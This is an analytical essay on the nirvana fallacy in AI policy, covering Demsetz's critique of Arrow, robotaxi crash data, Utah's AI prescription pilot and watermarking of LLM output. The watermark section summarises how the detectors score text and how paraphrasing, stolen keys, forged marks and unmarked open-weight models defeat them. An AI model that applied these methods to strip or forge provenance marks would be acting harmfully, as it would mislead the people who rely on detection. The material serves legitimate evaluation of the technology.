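# The nirvana fallacy in AI debates: judging AI and safety measures against perfection

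## Demsetz's argument and how it entered AI policy

The nirvana fallacy is the mistake of rejecting an option because it is imperfect, without showing that any feasible alternative is better. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the American economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared a real market with a perfect one, found a gap, and concluded that government should step in. He called this the "nirvana approach". Economists later changed the label to "nirvana fallacy", according to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use one of these names, and many more reason as Demsetz did without using either.

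### The dispute with Arrow

Demsetz criticized a single paper, Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of money into research. Arrow thought they put in too little. Research is risky because nobody can predict its output from its inputs, and firms can hardly insure themselves against failure. Inventors also capture only part of the value of what they find, because a buyer can copy an idea at little cost and patents cover only some of its uses. And information costs almost nothing to share once somebody has it, so its ideal price is close to zero, but nobody earns anything by producing it at that price. Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy would underinvest in invention "as compared with an ideal", and that optimal allocation would require the government or some other agency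 not run for profit to finance research.

Demsetz objected to inferring the second statement from the first. Whether government could improve on the market, he wrote, "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a book chapter on Demsetz, likens Arrow to a figure-skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second.

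An analyst who takes the nirvana approach compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and calls the arrangement inefficient because it falls short. Demsetz recommended what he called the comparative institution approach, in which the analyst compares the real alternatives with one another. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he lets the analyst use an ideal as a standard, provided that the analyst measures every practical alternative against it and picks the one likely to fall least short. If a market misses the ideal by 30 points and its proposed replacement would miss by 45, the analyst would choose the market.

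Arrow was less careless than this makes him sound. In his last pages, he asks how a government would decide what to spend on research and how it would keep its contractors efficient, and he cites a colleague's view that officials avoid risky projects. He also pointed out that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research, so his alternative had some track record. Demsetz acknowledged this discussion but complained that it never led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market. The complaint seems fair, because Arrow had declared non-profit finance "necessary" before he raised any doubts about how it would work.

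The economist Ronald Coase made a similar point before Demsetz did. In 1964, he said that people choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures", a remark Daniel Cole quotes in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013).

### Three errors

Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach left people prone to three particular errors, and he found all three in Arrow.

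Demsetz named one of the fallacies he saw in Arrow's argument "the grass is always greener". Arrow had studied the market closely and found faults in it, then assumed that government finance would do better.

Another is the fallacy of the free lunch, which is treating an ideal as though reaching it cost nothing. Arrow's ideal economy contained "commodity-options", contracts under which a buyer pays a fixed sum and the seller delivers a set quantity of some good only if a given state of the world comes about, such as wheat if the rains are good and nothing if they fail. With a full set of such contracts, people who dislike risk could pass it to people who mind it less, and fear of loss would no longer hold back risky projects. Real economies lack the full set, so Arrow called their handling of risk non-optimal. Demsetz asked readers to suppose that selling these contracts costs more than anyone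 would gain from them. In that case, a society wastes nothing by doing without them. In another 1969 paper, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), he stated the general principle that removing every imperfection is efficient only if doing so costs nothing.

Demsetz, however, supposed that cost without measuring it. The Fraser Institute's chapter goes further and counts the missing contracts as a market success, arguing that markets weed out whatever costs more than it is worth. That doesn't follow, because the contracts may be missing either because they are too expensive or because of some obstacle that a cheap reform would remove, and we can't tell which from their absence alone.

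Demsetz called the remaining error "people could be different", by which he meant counting as waste something that would disappear only if human nature changed. Arrow had observed that insurance blunts incentives. The owner of an insured building takes less care to prevent fires, so insurers limit what they cover, and many risks stay with the people who face them. Economists call this moral hazard. Demsetz agreed that it happens, but he classed it as an ordinary cost of providing insurance, like the cost of employees who slack off when nobody is watching. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. He treated the dislike of risk in the same way, reasoning that if people dislike risk, an efficient economy will spare them some of it. Government employees dislike risk too, and Demsetz thought that politicians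 held back improvements to the postal service for fear that layoffs would lose them votes.

Demsetz's verdict was narrower than some of his admirers suggest. In a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he wrote that a better arrangement than the insurance market might well exist, but that Arrow had not demonstrated one, so calling the market inefficient was "certainly" premature. He thought other criticisms were sound, such as the case for abolishing a legal monopoly, where the critic can name the replacement, market competition, and economists know roughly how it behaves.

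### The missing premise

Without the economics, the bad inference looks like this:

1. Arrangement A falls short of the ideal.
2. So we should replace A with B.

The argument lacks the premise that B would fall short by less than A, once real people run it and the drawbacks of switching are counted. Often the speaker never names B and only calls A unacceptable. B is then whatever will happen without A, and somebody still has to find out how bad that would be.

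A rule that rejects any option with expected harm above zero would reject every option, because every real option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Expected harm here is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Choosing the feasible option with the lowest total of expected harm and cost avoids this problem. In symbols, this is the option *a* that minimizes E[H(a)] + C(a), where H(a) is the harm that remains under that option, E denotes expected value, and C(a) is the option's cost, including any new harm it creates.

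Suppose a bank has three ways of dealing with payment fraud, with these monthly figures:

| Option | Expected fraud losses | Cost of the option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Staff check payments | $40,000 | $35,000 | $75,000 |
| Software checks payments | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |

A manager who insists on zero fraud must turn down all three options, while one who compares totals buys the software. Suppose the software also blocks honest customers, and the bank puts that harm at $40,000 a month. The software's total rises to $85,000, and the staff become the better choice. A critic who opposes the software for this reason commits no fallacy, even if the staff are very imperfect, because the critic has compared the two options.

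### When stopping most attempts is not enough

The bank example was based on the assumption that stopping half the fraud is worth about half as much as stopping all of it. This is a proportional benefit, one that grows with the share of cases a measure stops. Other measures have a threshold benefit, which appears only once they stop nearly all cases, because a single failure can cause most of the harm.

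Against 1,000 attempted frauds of $500 each, a filter that stops 90% of attempts cuts the expected loss from $500,000 to $50,000. But if thieves make 100 independent attempts to steal a secret that loses all its value the first time it is stolen, the same filter offers almost no protection. The chance that it stops all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would still let at least one through 63% of the time, and one that stops 99.9% would do so about 10% of the time.

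These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Against a single thief who can try only once, the 90% filter cuts the chance of disaster to one in ten. If all 100 thieves use the same trick, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the filter may do much better than calculated. If each thief learns from the last one's failure, it will do worse. So someone who says "somebody will get round it" may be lazily demanding perfection or making a sound estimate that the benefit is close to zero. The answer depends on how many attempts to expect and how much damage one success would do.

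The same questions apply to any partial measure, meaning a safety measure that prevents only some of the harm it targets. Such a measure can cause harm through false assurance, when people trust it more than it deserves.

### Zhang's three errors in AI regulation

Jiawei Zhang, a legal researcher at Berkeley and the Technical University of Munich, applied Demsetz's list to AI almost item by item in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). He finds the "grass is always greener" error in the demand for human oversight of automated decisions. Its supporters, he argues, list the weaknesses of machines without examining those of the people who would check them. He traces this partly to "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer human decisions even where an algorithm makes better ones. He finds the same error in calls for licences, audits and supervised trials of AI models, whose supporters point to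 the profit motive of AI companies and forget that governments often lack technical expertise, gather information badly and react slowly.

Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI. He reads Article 4, which lists forbidden kinds of content, as a zero-risk standard that no provider can meet. He expects providers to respond by making their chatbots refuse too much, turning ChatGPT into a "'Sorry'GPT", so that users lose answers they wanted. This is plausible, but Zhang gives no figures for refusals or for the harm that the rule prevents, and a comparison needs both. Much also depends on how strictly officials enforce the rule.

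Zhang's examples of "people could be different" include proposals for a legal duty on language models to tell the truth, since the models learn from the writing of people who are often careless with the truth. They also include overly strict explainability rules, which require a developer or user of an AI system to explain how it reached a decision. Zhang accepts that such rules can help, but he cites work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues on a double standard: some policies hold machines to a level of transparency that may be unattainable, while people need only give ordinary reasons. Human brains are opaque as well, and people are good at rationalising their motives afterwards. This is a strong point against a rule that demands a complete explanation. It has less force against a duty that nobody will meet perfectly but that still improves behaviour, as speed limits do.

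Zhang's own preferences need the same scrutiny. He shows that governments are imperfect regulators, but that alone does not establish that companies would regulate themselves better, just as the market's faults alone did not establish Arrow's conclusion. Zhang also argues that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their products safer, especially when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. That condition leaves out many harms. Customers can switch to another chatbot if they notice that theirs gives wrong answers, but a stranger defrauded by someone using a chatbot cannot put pressure on the company that way. As an example of harmful human intervention, Zhang cites Google's attempts to make its Gemini model more inclusive, which led it to produce historically false images, such as black Vikings. He does not compare this with how the model would have behaved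 had Google left it alone.

He says that he challenges the reasoning behind AI proposals, not the conclusion of any particular one. Read that way, the essay holds up well. It identifies what regulators still have to show and leaves open whether they can.

### Trust in regulators, trust in courts

Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), uses the term more combatively. He argues that legislators should mostly refrain from writing statutes for new technologies such as generative AI and let courts apply the general law of contract, property and negligence. Under the heading "The Nirvana Fallacy", he accuses lawmakers of picturing an ideal enforcer. Real agencies enforce the law selectively, sometimes for political reasons, and their staff have careers to protect. His best example is the US Food and Drug Administration. If it approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, the public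 blames it. If it delays a good drug, patients suffer or die, but no one can count them, so its officials have reason to be too cautious.

All of this belongs in the comparison, and advocates of new AI laws often skip it. But Dickinson sometimes assumes the worst regulator instead of the ideal one. At one point he writes that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". That doesn't fit his own account of California's 2018 privacy law, which he grants meaningfully expanded users' rights even though lobbyists shaped the text.

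The courts deserve the same suspicion. Dickinson's main cautionary tale is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking law whose loose wording let prosecutors and employers go after people for breaking workplace computer policies. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, after lower courts disagreed for years. The legislators wrote a bad law, but judges can also take a long time to repair a mistake. Cole describes a related criticism that the legal scholar Neil Komesar made of Richard Epstein, whose account of the common law Dickinson relies on. Epstein wanted far more property owners to be able to sue over regulation, and Komesar objected that he had not asked whether the courts could handle the cases.

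Cole argues that Demsetz had made the same mistake himself. In 1967, two years before his attack on Arrow, Demsetz published a well-known paper on why societies move from common to private property. He emphasized the cost of getting a group to agree on rules for a shared resource, where any member might hold out, and judged private ownership preferable. According to Cole, he did not try to estimate the cost of changing to private ownership, so the paper "exemplifies perfectly" the approach he later condemned. Demsetz gave private owners the benefit of the doubt, as Arrow had done for government. Cole adds that Demsetz may still have been right about private property but had not done enough to show it.

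In debates about AI, people use the argument for two purposes. Some use it to defend AI systems, saying that critics should compare driverless cars and AI doctors with fallible human drivers and doctors. That comparison needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people at the same task. Others use it to defend safety measures such as watermarks on AI-generated content, export controls on chips, pauses in development, and alignment methods that make models behave better without making them reliable. The alternative to such a measure is often not having it at all, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on whether a partial safeguard gives proportionate protection.

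## Driverless cars and AI doctors compared with people

By Demsetz's standard, a driverless car should be compared with the person who would otherwise be driving. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American think tank RAND, describes an early attempt to quantify that comparison. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled what would happen if regulators allowed the cars on the road early or held them back until they were almost flawless.

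In one scenario, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles driven in the United States. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt these cars faster, and they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

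The model assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and that they improve faster the more they drive. If so, waiting can hardly be the safer choice in the long run. But it is hard to tell whether a particular car is safer than a human driver, and Kalra and Groves said there was no accepted method for doing so. Kalra also feared that one bad crash could set off a backlash and stall the whole industry. She thought the right moment to put the cars on sale was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

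An essay published by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) makes a similar case and calls the mistake the nirvana fallacy, crediting Demsetz. It begins with Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber in 2018, and notes that about 3,700 other people died in road accidents worldwide that day. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2021. The author reasons that if driverless cars would cut that to 41,000, each year of delay means a thousand more deaths. The arithmetic is correct, but the author admits to not knowing the real numbers. The comparison with 3,700 deaths also means little without dividing by miles driven, because Uber's test cars accounted for a tiny share of the world's traffic. The author then concludes that markets, lawsuits and insurance would manage the risk better than regulators, but doesn't examine how well they do it, which is close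 to the "grass is always greener" error.

### The crash data

By 2026, advocates of driverless cars had safety data to cite. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles*, cited figures from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reported 94% fewer serious injuries and 93% fewer pedestrian injuries than for comparable human driving, over 220 million driverless miles in five cities. Veronique de Rugy (2026) built on his post in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, a column on the Cato Institute's site. Neither uses Demsetz's term, but both argue that delay kills people who can never be identified. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gave a later company figure of 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles, through June 2026.

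Tabarrok calls the evidence "not fully independent", and de Rugy acknowledges that the counts behind the percentages are small and come only from mapped city streets. She adds that no one has produced a competing dataset, but this supports the evidence less than it seems to, because other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage such a dataset would need.

A better check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that raw crash reports make driverless cars look worse than they are, because for years US rules made companies report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore took the reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes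 in which the automation was switched off, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They included crashes in which an airbag went off, for example, but not those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They concluded that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places over the same period. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 police-reportable crashes. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, but to erase the gap they would have had to overlook about 136 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted.

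Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied a lot between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported doubts from several researchers six months before the IIHS study. One of them, Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study comes closer to that, though it still depends on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily.

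Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also drive on highways. This matters more when comparing deaths than when comparing crashes, because city streets produce plenty of collisions per mile, but slow collisions rarely kill.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty. If they carry one passenger the rest of the time, they average half a person per mile. A taxi always has a driver, so with one passenger half the time it averages one and a half people. Even if the two crashed equally often, Koopman would expect a third as much harm to people inside the robotaxi. This could make Waymo's injury figures look better than its driving warrants. It would explain much less of the 68% drop in police-reportable crashes or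 the drop in injuries to pedestrians.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objected that remote staff help the cars out of trouble and that outsiders don't know how often. A pedestrian is equally safe whether software or a person in a call centre prevents a crash, but the difference matters for forecasts, because a much larger fleet might have fewer helpers per car or lose contact with all of them at once.

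Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, since miles driven by old software are weak evidence about new software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suspected a flawed update. But if most updates change little, resetting the count completely would throw away useful evidence.

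Zipper's main objection is that robotaxis could increase total driving. If they are 20% safer per mile but lead people to travel 30% more, crashes rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. The objection is sound for small safety gains, but if the cars really have 68% fewer crashes, driving would have to more than triple before total crashes rose. The case for robotaxis is weaker where they draw passengers from trains and buses, which are much safer than either robotaxis or human-driven cars.

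None of this settles whether robotaxis kill fewer people. Americans drive around 80 million miles for every road death. When Zipper wrote, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that dividing deaths by miles gives Waymo a higher death rate than human drivers. But at the human rate, we would expect about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles. If fatal crashes happen independently, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or more about 47% of the time. A fleet half as deadly would still have a 19% chance of two or more, and a fleet twice as deadly would have a 39% chance of two or fewer. So the two crashes show little either way, and Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for a clear conclusion. Koopman estimates that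 it would take around 2 billion miles, in which we would expect 25 deaths at the human rate.

Zipper names other options, such as devices that stop drivers from speeding, smaller cars, narrower lanes and traffic cameras. Many of these are cheap and have a record of reducing crashes. Here Demsetz's method works against the people who usually invoke it, because human driving as it is today isn't the only alternative to robotaxis. Zipper accepts that cities can adopt both robotaxis and these measures, but he worries that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to roads.

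### From city streets to freeways

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incidents. It then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

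The regulator said it imposed the ban because the incursions kept happening after Waymo had tried to correct them. The ban was narrow and left the city service running. An advocate could still call it an example of the nirvana fallacy, since people drive into construction zones too. But the crash record the advocate would cite comes overwhelmingly from city streets, and we can't infer from a low crash rate at 30 miles per hour how the same software handles a closed lane at 65. The state would need a comparison with human drivers on the same freeways if it wanted to make the ban permanent, and that comparison is missing.

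### Who bears the remaining harm

People judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts trusted it less afterwards, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Every algorithm eventually makes mistakes, so a public that reacts this way may reject one that would save lives. The industry may be tempted to attribute all criticism to algorithm aversion, even when critics have other reasons.

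Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that driverless cars should not be judged by total deaths alone. He imagines that they replace all other cars overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that a plain success. Koopman wants developers to meet several separate minimum standards. The cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, should not shift risk onto groups such as pedestrians or construction workers, and should obey traffic laws about as well as a reasonable person does.

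He says he isn't asking for perfection, and most of his standards compare the cars with human drivers. But if a car must pass every test, it can be rejected for failing one even if it would save thousands of lives, and the interests of the people it would have saved count too. One of his standards is that the cars shouldn't increase total transport risk by adding to the miles people drive. Nobody applies that test to a cheaper ordinary car. Waymo's figures so far show no shift of harm onto pedestrians, but driving into construction closures is one of the danger signs on Koopman's list.

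### The average doctor as a standard

In medicine, Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI* proposes an explicit human baseline. The think tank would let an AI system treat patients without a clinician if it performs at least as well as the average clinician at the same task, does not add to the health risks, and gives advice that patients can understand and act on without a doctor's help.

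Writers in the Cato Institute's 2026 series on AI in health care often compare AI with having no doctor at all. Gardner and Singer (2026), in *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, write that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care providers. They argue that the Food and Drug Administration makes matters worse, because a chatbot that gives individual medical guidance may count as a medical device and need costly approval, so developers keep their products vague. Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, would rely on clear liability, disclosure and patient choice instead of advance permission.

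Gardner and Singer are right that many patients' real alternative to AI is no care. Their evidence that AI would help those patients is weaker. They describe one man whose nerve condition an AI system identified after 50 years of medical visits. They also report that an extra primary care doctor per 10,000 people is associated with lifespans nearly two months longer, but that finding is about human doctors, who can examine patients and order tests.

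### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system handles about 190 common drugs. It may not start new prescriptions, change treatments or renew controlled substances.

Doctronic's main evidence came from 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits, so the two often reached the same plan from different diagnoses. Treating urgent-care patients is also different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days.

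The state planned three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme after it had started and called in April for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise spend months or years on outdated treatment. State officials refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

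The officials had a good answer for the first phase, but the board's worry applies mostly to the third. The board described what a doctor ought to do at each refill. Finding out how often busy doctors actually do it requires data. An ideal doctor is a poor baseline for judging AI, just as an ideal market is a poor baseline for judging real markets.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, which look decent. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The 97% figure is generous because it gives the AI two chances to get a doctor's approval. Neither doctor would have approved the remaining 3%,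 or 30 in every 1,000 recommended renewals, on the information the AI had gathered. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who judged 31% of these referrals overcautious.

Utah officials have since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. In October the state added three pilots, including one for first-time acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

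### Why agreement is a poor measure

The slides also say that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring up to a point, but agreement doesn't measure what happens to patients. The AI gets credit for making the same mistake as the doctor and is marked wrong when it is right and the doctor isn't.

An agreement rate can reveal little about how well an AI performs. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) reports that an AI agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home agreed with individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, about as often as the clinicians agreed with each other (59.7%). But the agent caught 97.5% of emergencies, while the clinicians caught 60%. If emergencies were rare, an agent that missed most of them could have had a similar agreement rate.

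Doctronic's agreement figures would not show some harms. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out. An AI could decide every refill correctly, and a patient's cancer could still go unnoticed because the patient stopped seeing a doctor. To detect such harms, Utah would have to follow similar patients with and without the service and count hospital visits, drug reactions and missed doses.

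### An average doctor, a doctor with AI, or nobody

Studies of AI doctors get different results partly because they test different things. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a language model beat emergency doctors when both worked from text records. Somebody had already examined those patients and written down what seemed important. Live conversation is harder. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of 120 telehealth encounters, primary care doctors equalled or beat an AI in every area. The doctors scored 84% on listing possible diagnoses and the AI scored 73%, but with 30 encounters in each group, the margins of error overlap.

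Bean and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine*, tested chatbots and members of the public on written medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so in only about a third, no better than a control group. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, a chatbot's score when working alone is a poor guide to how much it will help a worried person.

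Whether an AI is judged good enough can depend on what it is compared with, even when everyone agrees on how well it performs. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, an average doctor makes 20 serious errors, an AI alone makes 30, and a doctor using the AI makes 15, while 100 patients would be seriously harmed without care. The AI alone is worse than a doctor with or without it, but far better than no care. Paragon's standard would keep it from treating patients alone, including those who have no doctor. If the AI alone made 18 errors, it would pass, even in a clinic where a doctor using it would do better.

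The overall effect depends on who switches to the AI. With these invented numbers, every 1,000 people who move from no care to the AI avoid 70 serious harms, and every 1,000 who leave their doctor for it suffer 10 more. The AI reduces serious harm overall if fewer than seven people leave a doctor for each person who previously had no care.

In Utah, no one yet knows that ratio. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. If he is even roughly right, many of the company's users would otherwise have run out of pills. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that the state had no robust evidence of benefits,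 because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

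## Watermarks and chip export controls that can be evaded

The usual alternative to watermarking AI-generated text is leaving it unmarked, so a watermark may be worth having even if it makes only some of the text detectable and people can remove it.

### How a detector scores a text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark design that researchers still test. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software puts the previous token into a formula, which the company can keep secret, to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then slightly raises the odds of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern.

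Anyone who has the formula can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The detector then works out how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who knows nothing about the lists would use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number.

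If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, give or take about 7. A text with 140 has a z-score of about 5.7, which only about one unmarked text in 130 million would reach. If someone then rewords parts of it and the count drops to 120, the z-score falls to about 2.8, which about one unmarked text in 430 would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so their detector would catch the original and miss the edited version.

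The edited text still contains evidence of the watermark, though. If 60% of the tokens were green in a text four times as long, z would be back at 5.7. Editing weakens detection gradually, and a longer text needs more editing to hide the watermark.

In tests, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on, so the watermark is weak in memorised text and in many lines of computer code.

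### Removal in theory and in practice

Falahati and Golab's *Fragile by Design* models paraphrasing as a game between the company that watermarks a text and an opponent who rewrites it. It proves that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay's *Catch-22* describes a similar trade-off, in which watermarks that survive more editing are also easier to detect without the key.

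An earlier theoretical paper argued that a long series of small random edits could erase any watermark without spoiling the text. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested its two main assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. The first was that an edited text soon loses all trace of the original. They gave language models an edited text and two possible originals, and passed the hardest cases to stronger models. Even after hundreds of edits, the models picked the right original in all 4,555 tests. The second assumption was that an attacker has a reliable automatic judge to reject bad edits, but the best judge they tried was only about 77% accurate. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had suffered.

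The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem assumes an ideal paraphraser, while the experiment tested particular tools. But 10% probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Falahati and Golab say that even imperfect paraphrasers easily break a watermark. *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes paraphrasing tools that two researchers tuned to defeat watermarks, at a price "a teenager with a credit card" could afford. One of them, Lukas, still calls watermarks "immature" rather than useless.

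Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an essay or a product review probably won't work hard to remove a watermark. The fact that some people can remove watermarks is a weak objection to using them against fake reviews and spam, where the benefit is roughly proportional to the share of text caught. It is a much stronger objection to relying on a watermark to expose a single forged document in a court case, because the forger has a strong incentive to remove it.

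### Better reasons to doubt watermarks

Watermark detectors can lead to false accusations. With a threshold of 4, the formula implies that a detector will flag about 30 in a million human-written essays. A school system that lowered the threshold to 2.8, to catch the edited text in the example above, would flag more than 2,000. The true rate can also be higher than the formula implies, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. One reason is that repeated phrases are counted more than once. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay that repeats the name 30 times has it counted 30 times as evidence of a watermark, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once. MBZUAI also mentions research on stealing watermark keys and planting fake marks to frame people.

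Many models carry no watermark. Software adds the mark while the model chooses its words, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) can run it without that step. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an attacker with an equally strong model can ask that model for a fresh answer instead of removing the watermark. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so access to unmarked models may well be a bigger weakness than the editing of marked text.

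A remaining worry is that readers may assume a human wrote any text without a detected watermark. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 1,000 texts, that 400 of those came from models with watermarks, and that the detector catches 90% of the 400. It flags 360 texts and leaves 640, of which AI wrote 140, or 22%. The share was 50% before anyone ran the detector, so the lack of a flag is some evidence that a human wrote the text. But a reader who treats it as proof will be wrong more than one time in five. If readers used to be wary of every text and now trust any that the detector doesn't flag, those 140 texts could do more harm than before.

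### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking has to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. Unlike China's content rules as Zhang read them, the article doesn't demand zero risk, so a company hasn't broken the law merely because someone removed a mark.

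The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came on the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Ropes & Gray notes that companies don't have to label what their systems produced before August. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) summarises.

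A flexible standard is harder to enforce. Regulators may need to check whether a company marks its text, and without the watermark's key they would have to infer this from the model's behaviour. One such test, described in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), works only where the model could plausibly choose any of several words, and it can't distinguish some ordinary word preferences from a watermark.

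### How chips get past the controls

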